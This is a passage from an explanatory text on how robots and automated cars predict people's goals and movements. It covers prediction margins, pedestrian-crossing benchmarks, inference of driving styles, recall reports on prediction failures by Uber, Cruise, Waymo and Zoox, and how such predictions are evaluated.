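| Three vehicles: success | 24.5% | 88.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles: positions outside the margin (target 10%) | – | 40.4% | 7.1% |

When the researchers updated the margin but not the forecaster, the success rate with three vehicles was only 87.5%, and the margins began to change again if the updates continued. All the vehicles used similar planning programs, so the test does not show whether the margins would stabilize around people.

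Newer methods differ in when their guarantees hold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold on average over a long run from those that hold once repeated updates have settled down and those that hold after each update. A robot could meet a 90% guarantee on average over a long run and still make most of its errors during the busiest hour of the day.

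### Robots that freeze in crowds

Wide margins can leave a robot with no acceptable way forward, which researchers call the *freezing robot problem*. Suppose a robot and two people each have a radius of 0.4 metres, and the people stand with their centres 2.4 metres apart. The robot needs 1.6 metres between their centres to fit through. If it adds a margin of 0.5 metres for each person, it needs 2.6 metres and stops, although there is room to pass.

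In Binny and Dixit's test with two vehicles, 43% of runs without a margin had collisions. Setting the margin only once prevented every collision, but 9.5% of runs failed because the vehicle did not arrive in time.

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by simulating how a crowd would react to each plan and recalculating the margin to match. In tests with ten simulated people, where the robot replanned at every step, the margins contained 90% of the predicted paths and the robot took 11.3 seconds on average. A more cautious method, which adjusted its margins from recent errors, contained 96% but took 13 seconds. A fixed margin contained only 82%, yet that robot also took 11.3 seconds and succeeded in all 100 tests, compared with 97 and 96 for the other two. Higher coverage did not bring more success, though the differences were small. The test crowd followed the same rules as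 the crowd in the robot's own simulations, which made its reactions unusually easy to predict.

When the robot finds no acceptable plan, it continues with its last one. The guarantee no longer holds if it does this for more than five steps, or 1.25 seconds. Stopping instead may be safe in a corridor, but not on a level crossing. A robot that expects people to make room can often keep moving, but it then relies on a model of their behaviour again.

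### When to help, wait, ask or stop

A robot arm at the table could run through these steps after every update:

1. **Stop** if the next movement could bring the arm into contact with her before it can brake. This check uses her reachable set and ignores her supposed goal. If stopping would leave hot coffee above her hand, the arm should move to a safe position planned in advance.
2. If her recent pushes fit no listed goal, check whether she has changed her mind. If that does not explain them, give back control and **ask** what she wants.
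3. **Help** with a goal once its probability, averaged over the possible values of β, is high enough for the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, that meant 80% before turning towards a mug. Leave her able to override the arm.
4. If no goal is likely enough, **ask** if the answer is worth the interruption. Otherwise **wait** before choosing a mug, and meanwhile make only movements that suit both.

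## Predicting pedestrians and drivers for automated driving

A car needs much more warning than a robot arm, because it cannot stop in a tenth of a second. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² takes

$$t=\frac{v}{a}=4.5\text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=30\text{ m}$$

to stop. Braking at 8 m/s², which is near the limit for an ordinary car, takes 1.7 seconds and 11 metres, but it throws the passengers forward and may surprise the driver behind. With an early prediction, the car can respond mildly. If it slows to 20 mph while it is unsure whether a pedestrian will step out, its gentle stopping distance falls to 13 metres. Like moving the arm forward between the two mugs, slowing a little is reasonable either way.

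An automated car has to predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of it, what manoeuvre another driver will make (such as changing lanes or giving way), and where everyone will be over the next few seconds. The first two predictions each have a short list of possible answers, much like a goal set. Trajectory forecasters make the third, but a forecaster with a low average displacement error can still fail to predict the rare pedestrian who turns into the road.

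### Wanting to cross and crossing

Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, distinguish the intention to cross, which is a state of mind, from the act of crossing, which a camera can record. A woman who wants to reach the shop opposite intends to cross whether or not a lorry is coming. As in the mug example, this is her goal, and the traffic affects only when she acts on it. Most systems described as predicting "crossing intention" actually predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

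Two sets of recordings dominate this work. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which has 346 clips lasting 5 to 15 seconds, mostly from Europe and some in rain or snow. Its labels describe what pedestrians near the road did, such as looking, slowing down or waving, and how the driver responded. JAAD also has intention labels, but they mark every bystander as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to cross, and Rasouli and Kotseruba consider them too biased to use.

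The PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) dataset contains more than six hours of driving video from central Toronto, all recorded in daylight and dry weather, along with the car's exact speed. To label intention, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) showed people a clip of about three seconds for each of 1,842 pedestrians and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Each label is the average of 15 answers on a five-point scale. The observers agreed closely, except about people who were looking at a phone or standing near a bus stop. As in Baker and colleagues' experiment with moving dots, the labels record observers' judgments. These may differ from what the pedestrians wanted, since nobody asked the pedestrians themselves.

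The observers thought that about 1,410 of the pedestrians wanted to cross. Of these, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Only two people crossed when the observers had thought they didn't want to. Knowing who wants to cross is therefore a good way to rule out people who won't, but a car that expected everyone who wanted to cross to step out would be wrong 64% of the time.

### What 93% accuracy leaves out

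Researchers mostly use the test from *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021). A network takes about half a second of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will start crossing one to two seconds later. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) lists the results of 16 networks. The best accuracy on the PIE dataset rose from 86% for networks from 2020 to 93% for those from 2023. The paper's own network, which combines the pedestrian's path, the video and a map of nearby road users, also scores 93%.

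Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program predicts crossings when most pedestrians do not cross. On the full JAAD dataset, a program that always predicted "no crossing" would be right about 80% of the time. A network called PedFormer is right 93% of the time but detects only 46% of the crossings. TrajFusionNet+ is right 89% of the time but detects 82% of them. Out of 100 JAAD sequences, about 20 end in a crossing. TrajFusionNet+ would detect 16 of those, miss four and raise about nine false alarms.

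The warning also comes late. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and would reach the pedestrian's path just as she steps out. With two seconds' warning, it has 27 metres left and must brake at 3.4 m/s² to stop in time. With one second's warning, it must brake at 6.7 m/s². TrajFusionNet+ takes about 0.2 seconds to process the video and make a prediction, not counting the time needed to detect and track the pedestrian. With that delay, a car given one second's warning must brake at about 8.4 m/s², which many cars could not manage.

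Rasouli and Kotseruba found that prediction gets harder as the car goes faster. They measured average precision, which is high when the pedestrians a network rates as most likely to cross are the ones who do. On PIE, PedFormer scored 0.95 when the car was stationary and 0.16 when it was moving at more than 30 km/h (19 mph). Part of the drop occurred because 79% of the sequences ended in a crossing when the car was stationary, but fewer than 4% did at the higher speeds. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.79 and 0.04. PedFormer was still better than guessing at the higher speeds, but a car that braked at every warning from the network would brake mostly for people who did not cross.

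The predictions can also change back and forth as the car approaches. PedFormer was right about 89% of individual sequences in PIE. When a pedestrian counted as correct only if every prediction about them was right, its accuracy fell to 80%, and that of the other three networks tested fell to between 72% and 74%. A car that followed such predictions directly might brake, speed up and brake again.

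Some of the networks' success may come from the human driver. Without the car's speed as an input, TrajFusionNet+ detected 76% of the crossings in PIE instead of 88%. A person was driving in those recordings and may have slowed down after noticing the pedestrian. The network could then infer the driver's judgement from the car's speed. An automated car that waits for the prediction before slowing down would not have that clue.

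### Testing on another dataset

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained 11 networks on one dataset and tested them on another, without using the car's speed as an input. All did much worse when moved between PIE and JAAD, and some did worse than random guesses based on how often people crossed. General-purpose video networks did about as well as those designed for pedestrians, although the specialised networks usually do better when the training and test data come from the same dataset.

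The researchers also checked the calibration of one of the general-purpose networks. When it was tested on the dataset it had been trained on, a standard correction reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 7.4 to 4.2 percentage points. They then averaged the predictions of three copies, each trained on a different dataset, and found that the correction increased the gap from 7.7 to 8.5 points. The improvement therefore did not carry over to the second test. This matters because if a car is designed to slow down once the predicted probability of a crossing passes 20%, that probability has to be accurate on streets the designer has never recorded.

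In an easier test in 2026, Landry and Akhloufi trained each network on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed, and then tested it on each dataset. The table compares its accuracy with that of the usual version, which was trained and tested on a single dataset.

| Network | PIE: usual | PIE: trained on both | JAAD: usual | JAAD: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 93% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
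| PCPA (2020) | 86% | 81% | 83% | 70% |
| SF-GRU (2020) | 82% | 78% | 84% | 67% |
| Network by Yang and colleagues (2022) | 89% | 61% | 83% | 20% |

The last network predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross. TrajFusionNet+ did far better, though its accuracy on PIE fell by five points. Removing the speed accounts for about three of those points, since its accuracy without speed was only 90% even when it was trained on PIE alone. But TrajFusionNet+ was trained on examples from both datasets, so the test does not show how well it would work in a third city.

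### Vision-language models

A vision-language model has learned from a much wider range of scenes, so it might cope better with unfamiliar streets. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro half-second clips from JAAD, with a box around the pedestrian and a note on whether the car was slowing down. They asked it whether the person would be crossing a second later. Without any training on the task, the model was right 73% of the time on the part of JAAD that covers pedestrians near the road. An earlier method using GPT-4V had scored 57%, and the best of the trained networks in their comparison had scored 70%.

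That lead is doubtful. With only 126 test clips, a difference of three points could easily be chance. The published figures also suggest that the methods were tested on different mixtures of cases. Gemini found 69% of the crossings, and 96% of the crossings it predicted took place. Those figures fit an accuracy of 73% only if nearly 80% of the test cases were crossings, so always answering "crossing" would have been more accurate. The same calculation for the trained networks gives a share of crossings between 62% and 67%. In the one example the researchers describe in detail, Gemini's explanation describes the pedestrian as having already started to cross, which is easier to recognise than an intention.

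*VLM-VPI* (2026) reports a larger advantage in CARLA, a driving simulator. A small vision-language model with no training on the task beat trained methods by 9.9 to 18.8 percentage points. However, the trained methods learned from positions, speeds and distances, while the vision-language model also received images. The pedestrians were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about predicting real ones.

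Newer models will probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a car also needs the answer within a fraction of a second. According to *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), some researchers use a large model to label recordings or to train a smaller one. The smaller model may be fast enough to run in the car, but it can learn the large model's mistakes.

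### Inferring how someone drives

Another driver's next manoeuvre depends partly on their style, which is an internal state. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, describe style with a few numbers in two standard traffic models. One model sets the gap that a driver wants to keep from the car ahead:

$$g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

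Here $g_0$ is the gap the driver leaves in stationary traffic, *T* is the time gap they like to keep, *v* is their speed, $\Delta v$ is how fast they are closing in, and *a* and *b* are their preferred acceleration and braking. The other model predicts a lane change when

$$\Delta a_{\text{driver}} + p\,(\Delta a_{\text{new follower}} + \Delta a_{\text{old follower}}) > \Delta a_{\text{min}}$$

Each $\Delta a$ on the left is the acceleration a driver would gain from the change. The politeness *p* is 0 for a driver who ignores the cars behind and 1 for a driver who gives those cars' gains as much weight as their own.

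Suppose a driver would gain 0.5 m/s² by changing lanes, the car behind in the new lane would lose 0.8, and the car behind in the old lane would gain 0.1. The table uses the researchers' typical values for three kinds of driver.

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Gap wanted at a steady 30 m/s | 64 m | 47 m | 30 m |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
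| Changes lanes in the example | No | Yes | Yes |

These drivers follow rules instead of planning, so the method does not assume that they are rational, though it does assume that the rules are right.

The automated car starts with many guesses about the numbers that describe each driver's style. Every 0.75 seconds, it calculates what each guess would have predicted and gives more weight to those that came closer to what the driver did. A guess whose predicted speed is off by 0.5 metres per second gets about 55 times the weight of one that is off by 1.5. This applies Bayes' rule to driving styles, as the earlier example did to mugs. The car only observes other drivers, whereas the one built by Sadigh and colleagues also took actions to see how they would react.

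### The most that inference could be worth

Sunberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much a car could gain by inferring other drivers' parameters. They simulated a car that had to move from the right-hand lane of a four-lane motorway to the left-hand lane, and compared a planner that knew every driver's parameters exactly with one that treated all drivers as normal. The upper limit is the difference in performance between the two planners.

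The difference was large when the drivers' traits were unrelated to one another. If the designer accepted an average of 0.5 episodes of hard braking per run, counting every car on the road, the all-knowing planner reached the lane in half the time, 9.0 seconds sooner. If the car had to finish in an average of 10 seconds, the all-knowing planner halved the episodes of hard braking, with 0.40 fewer per run.

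How much of this a car could gain by watching depended on how strongly the traits were correlated. When they were unrelated, a planner that considered the whole range of guesses closed about half of the gap, while one that acted on the single best guess did little better than one that treated everyone alike. Drivers spent most of their time near their preferred speed, so the car could easily learn that speed but not how they would respond if it pulled in front of them. When all the traits rose and fell together, the car could infer the others from speed, and both planners closed the whole gap. Real drivers' traits are probably partly correlated.

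In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) made the task harder by giving the car only one kilometre to change lanes three times. A planner that assumed every driver was normal often succeeded but caused many unsafe moments, meaning hard braking or very slow driving by any car. A planner that assumed each driver's style was redrawn at random at every step was safer but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. The best planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with these two. Hindsight optimization, the method used for the robot arm, did nearly as well except when the drivers' traits were largely unrelated.

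They also gave the planners the wrong range of driving styles. As with β, the more cautious error did less harm. Performance fell only slightly when the planners assumed too wide a range, but significantly when they assumed too narrow a one.

In both studies, the simulated drivers followed the same two models that the car used to interpret them, and collisions were impossible. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their work. It was designed to reproduce the flow of traffic, and its drivers have no changing intentions, such as deciding to take the next exit. The halved times are therefore evidence that driving style can matter a great deal, but they cannot be used to predict how much time a real car would save.

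### Predicting everyone together

Most driver models also assume that only one driver influences the other. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, say this is reasonable for following another car but not for merging, where each driver responds to the other. Game-theoretic models cover both drivers, but usually assume they maximise a reward and do not communicate. In the researchers' alternative, each driver has a plan and a belief about what the other will do, and changes the plan only when the risk feels too high. A driver who tolerates little risk gives way early, while one who tolerates more carries on and looks aggressive. The model produced plausible merges in simulation, but the researchers left a detailed comparison with real drivers for later.

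Forecasters can capture some of this through *joint prediction*, which gives probabilities for combinations of paths. Suppose two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles that is wide enough for only one, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts would give each car a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying them implies a 25% chance that both enter the gap and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast can give 50% to each car going first and almost nothing to a collision. One way to compute it is to predict a short step for everyone, then use those steps to predict the next:

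$$P(\text{all paths}) = \prod_t P(\text{everyone's step at } t \mid \text{everyone's steps before } t)$$

Other road users react to the automated car, so the forecast should also depend on what the car plans to do. Suppose the woman at the kerb steps out 80% of the time if the car slows down and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If drivers in the recordings slowed down half the time, a forecast that ignored the car's plan would give a 45% chance that she steps out, which is wrong in both cases.

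Those two figures are difficult to learn from recordings. A pedestrian may step out because a driver slowed down, or the driver may slow down because the pedestrian has started to step out. A network can learn that slowing down and stepping out go together without learning which caused which. It might then overestimate how many people would step out if the car slowed down first.

Published systems increasingly make several of these predictions at once. PedFormer predicts both the pedestrian's path and whether they will cross. TrajFusionNet+ first predicts where the pedestrian will appear in the image and how fast the car will be going over the next two seconds, then uses both to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. The 2025 research model by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo makes joint forecasts one step at a time. Waymo's driverless passenger cars may use different software from the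 published model.

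## Road incidents in which a wrong prediction played a part

Automated cars in the United States have had several collisions after wrongly predicting how another road user would move. Companies describe such faults in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In most of the cases below, the recall was a software update that the company had already sent to its own cars.

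### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The worst of these crashes came before most of the systems now on the road. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

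The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
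|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
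| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could predict that they would cross only from their speed and direction, and only if it had labelled them pedestrians continuously. As in the example at the table, the set of goals omitted the true one, but here the consequences were more serious. Crossing there was illegal, but it was an efficient way to reach the other side, so inverse planning would have explained her movements if the far side of the road had been on the list of goals.

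Losing the pedestrian's earlier positions made the problem worse. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4.3 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in the 3.1 seconds between the first detection and the second "bicycle" reading. In the 0.3 seconds between the "vehicle" readings at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, she would have moved only about 40 centimetres. If the software had kept all her positions, even the constant-velocity rule would probably have predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

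An early prediction would have made the crash easy to avoid. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it could have stopped in time by braking gently, at 2.7 m/s².

### The brakes and the operator

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres away and would have had to brake at 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to a maximum of 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum.

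Uber's car did not brake hard before it hit the woman. In an emergency, the system was designed to hold back the brakes for one second, without warning the operator, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid a collision after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Most of the drop in speed by then came from slowing for a planned turn.

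The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and she was looking down for most of the final six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

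The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With ideal sensors, the braking prevented the collision in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The wrong prediction was one of several failures, and any of a few other safeguards could have compensated for it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

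### A bendy bus and a towed pickup

Later cases involved vehicles that moved in unusual ways. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus (two sections joined by a flexible connection) pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

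A few seconds of outdated information can cause an error of this size. Suppose a bus is moving at 10 metres per second and starts braking at 2 m/s² just as its front disappears from view. A car that predicts a constant speed will place the bus 4 metres too far ahead after two seconds and 9 metres after three.

Cruise traced the fault to an update it had released that January. It sent a new version to all 300 affected cars two days after the crash and said the problem would not recur.

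In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, with part of the pickup sticking out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

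Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to the pickup staying at an angle to the tow truck and not following directly behind it. Waymo's software could wrongly predict how a vehicle in that position would move. Waymo does not describe the path its cars predicted, but the software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles normally do.

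The second collision shows how software errors differ from most human ones. If one driver misjudges a strange-looking load, the next may well judge it correctly, but all 444 cars in Waymo's recall could have made the same mistake with such a truck until Waymo updated them. The company finished the update on 12 January 2024.

### Too sure that a car would pull out

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how its software could fail when another car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, plans its path accordingly, and cannot correct the plan in time.

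Zoox does not say what path the robotaxi chose, but a hypothetical example shows why confidence matters. Suppose the robotaxi can either slow down, which carries a penalty of 1, or pass behind the other car. Passing behind carries no penalty if the other car pulls out, but causes a crash with a penalty of 1,000 if it stops. Passing behind is then the better choice only if the other car is more than 99.9% likely to pull out. If the software puts that probability at 99.95%, it will pass behind, because the expected penalty is only 0.5. But if the true probability is 90%, the expected penalty is 100, and slowing down would have been much better, even though the software was right about what the other driver would most likely do.

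Zoox's simulations showed the problem only at speeds above 40 mph. One likely reason is that a slower car needs less room to stop after a wrong prediction. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash, then restarted service two days later in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

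Software can also predict collisions too readily. Zoox's *Chronology*, submitted with another recall in 2025, describes two crashes from April 2024 involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle from behind.

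Only the San Francisco entry clearly describes a wrong prediction. In Las Vegas, the software may have predicted the cyclist's path correctly but left too much room.

These crashes show that Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, although its solution was dangerous. Lowering a car's threshold for braking makes it less likely to hit whoever is in front, but increases the danger to whoever is behind. Better prediction reduces both risks. Before braking hard, a car also has to predict whether the vehicle behind can stop.

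### Losing sight of a police officer

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might not obey hand signals properly. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

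This error is closely related to goal inference, because the officer's gesture shows what the officer wants the car to do. A driver who has seen an officer's raised hand knows the instruction still applies when a lorry passes between them. If the car moved because it could no longer see the hand, it made a mistake like the one in Tempe, where the software discarded what it had already observed.

### Four causes and their remedies

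These incidents suggest four ways for a prediction to go wrong, and some crashes involved more than one.

| Cause | Where it appears | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Uber: no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Allow for movements that fit no listed goal |
| Lost motion history | Uber: changes of label; perhaps Waymo's hand-signal collision | Keep past observations when a label changes or something blocks the view |
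| Unusual object | Cruise: articulated bus; Waymo: towed pickup | Rely more on how the object is actually moving |
| Overconfidence | Zoox: the car creeping out of a driveway | Check calibration, and plan for the less likely outcome too |

The remedies can conflict, because Uber's software discarded too much of its earlier data, while Cruise's relied too long on what it had detected of the front of the bus. A car should keep a record of a hidden object but lower its confidence in that record over time, much as the workbench robot gradually allows for a change of goal.

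A simple rule that assumes a vehicle will keep moving as it just has would probably have forecast the pickup's path well, because the tow truck was driving straight ahead. The same rule would not have predicted that the car in the driveway would stop. This is one argument for running a simple forecaster alongside a learned one and slowing down when their forecasts differ, although a car that slowed too readily would have the braking problem again.

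Uber's software relied on assumptions about how people follow the rules of the road, and Cruise's and Waymo's errors concerned how vehicles move. None of these errors came from assuming that people are too rational in the Boltzmann sense, and a more realistic value of β would not have fixed them. It might have made the Zoox car less certain, but only if its software used a Boltzmann model, and the company does not say whether it did.

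### What incident reports leave out

Recall reports give little information about how often a problem arises. Waymo's report lists two collisions with a badly towed pickup, but not how many times its cars had passed similar loads safely. Two collisions in ten encounters would mean that the software handled that situation very poorly, while two in 10,000 would suggest an unusual combination of circumstances. Waymo calls such encounters exceptionally rare but gives no number.

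Crash reports do not include successful predictions. If a car correctly predicts that a child will run into the road and slows down in time, nobody files a report. Many wrong predictions also go unreported, because the other driver makes room or the car has time to correct itself. Crash reports also depend heavily on what other drivers do. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The total does not show how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

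The number of recalls also depends on what companies and regulators count as a defect. Zoox initially told NHTSA that its hard-braking problems were not a defect, and it did not decide to file a recall until March 2025, almost a year after the crashes. Cruise filed within two weeks. A company may therefore have more recalls because its software is worse or just because it reports more.

The companies also write these reports themselves, and the reports are short. Both Cruise and Waymo entered "not reported" in the space for the cause, although they described the fault elsewhere on the form. A few paragraphs are not enough for outside researchers to check whether the prediction, the sensors or the planner failed. The NTSB could distinguish these failures in Tempe because it had the car's data. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026.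 NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records one injury, but an open investigation is not evidence that a wrong prediction was to blame.

Claims that an update has fixed a problem also need checking. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from December 2025, described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The fault may not have been a prediction error, but the same doubt applies to updates meant to correct predictions.

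### Setting the incidents beside crash rates

Crash rates give a better picture of overall safety than individual incidents because they also count uneventful miles. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, a figure Rivers repeats in the article on the November recalls. A few strange collisions are compatible with that rate and do not show that the cars predict other road users worse than people do.

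But the crash rate does not show that automated cars predict better than human drivers, either. An automated car can avoid crashes by keeping to the speed limit, watching in every direction and never driving drunk, even if it is worse than a person at predicting what a pedestrian will do. Wrong predictions could have played a part in all five of the remaining crashes or in none of them. An average can also hide a problem in one setting. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events, so they would not have affected its crash rate.

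Outsiders would need records from ordinary driving to judge the predictions themselves. For example, a company could publish how often pedestrians stepped into the road when its cars had estimated a 10% chance that they would, with separate figures for people near crosswalks and people away from them.

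## Testing whether goal inference helps people

To find out whether goal inference helps people, a designer has to test the predictions first, then the robot that acts on them, and then the robot with people. A company that checks how often pedestrians step out when its cars predict a 10% chance that they will is testing only the predictions. A robot can predict well without helping anyone, and one that often guesses wrong can still save people time.

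| Stage | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score predictions on recorded data | Wrong or late guesses, false confidence, poor results on new people | Anything that depends on how people respond to the robot |
| 2. Run the whole system in simulation | Predictions that keep changing, slow computation, a planner that misuses good predictions | Habits and reactions that nobody built into the simulated people |
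| 3. Study people using the robot | Surprise, resistance, over-reliance, changes in how people steer | Rare failures, and effects that take weeks to appear |

Each stage is slower and riskier than the one before, so this order makes sense. Skipping the second stage can give misleading results. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (*Closing the Loop*, 2025) paired several forecasters with two planners and ran each pair through 50 difficult traffic scenes. One planner considered only the most likely path for each road user, while the other kept back-up plans for less likely paths. The simulator scored the driving from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort.

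With the simpler planner, the forecaster that was most accurate on recordings scored 0.65, and a rule that just continued each road user's current motion scored 0.70. With the back-up planner, the forecaster scored 0.84 and the rule scored 0.75. Forecasts that jumped between different paths seemed especially harmful with the simpler planner, because the car kept changing its plan. Even when the researchers gave that planner everyone's true future path, the car caused a collision in 12% of the scenes, compared with 2% for the back-up planner.

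One collision changes these rates by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The other road users followed recorded movements and never reacted to the car, so the test could not reveal mistakes about how people respond to it.

### Measuring the predictions

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* measures a robot's best guess in two ways. The *first correct guess* is the first step at which the robot guesses the right goal, and the *last incorrect guess* is the last step at which it guesses a wrong one. Suppose a person is making a stew, and the robot guesses salad at step 1, stew at step 2, salad at steps 3 and 4, and stew from then on. Its first correct guess is at step 2 and its last incorrect guess is at step 4.

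A robot's first correct guess about what a person is reaching for may be luck. If there are two mugs, a robot that guesses at random will be right on its first guess in half of all reaches. The time of the last incorrect guess shows when the robot settled on the right answer, but neither this measure nor the time of the first correct guess distinguishes a guess made with 51% confidence from one made with 99%.

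Log loss takes confidence into account. It is the average, over *N* predictions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true goal $g_i^*$:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln b_i(g_i^*)$$

A robot that assigns 90% probability to the true goal has a loss of 0.11 on that prediction. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6.

To check calibration, the tester groups predictions by how confident the robot was, then compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_k$ in each group:

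$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|$$

### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose two predictors each predict the right mug in 75 of 100 reaches. The first has 95% confidence every time. The second has 90% confidence on 50 clear reaches, where it is right 45 times, and 60% confidence on 50 ambiguous ones, where it is right 30 times. As in the earlier example, the arm turns towards a mug only if the predictor's confidence is above 80%. The remaining penalty is 4 after a correct turn, 9 after a wrong one and 5 if the arm moves forward between the mugs.

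| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 75% | 75% |
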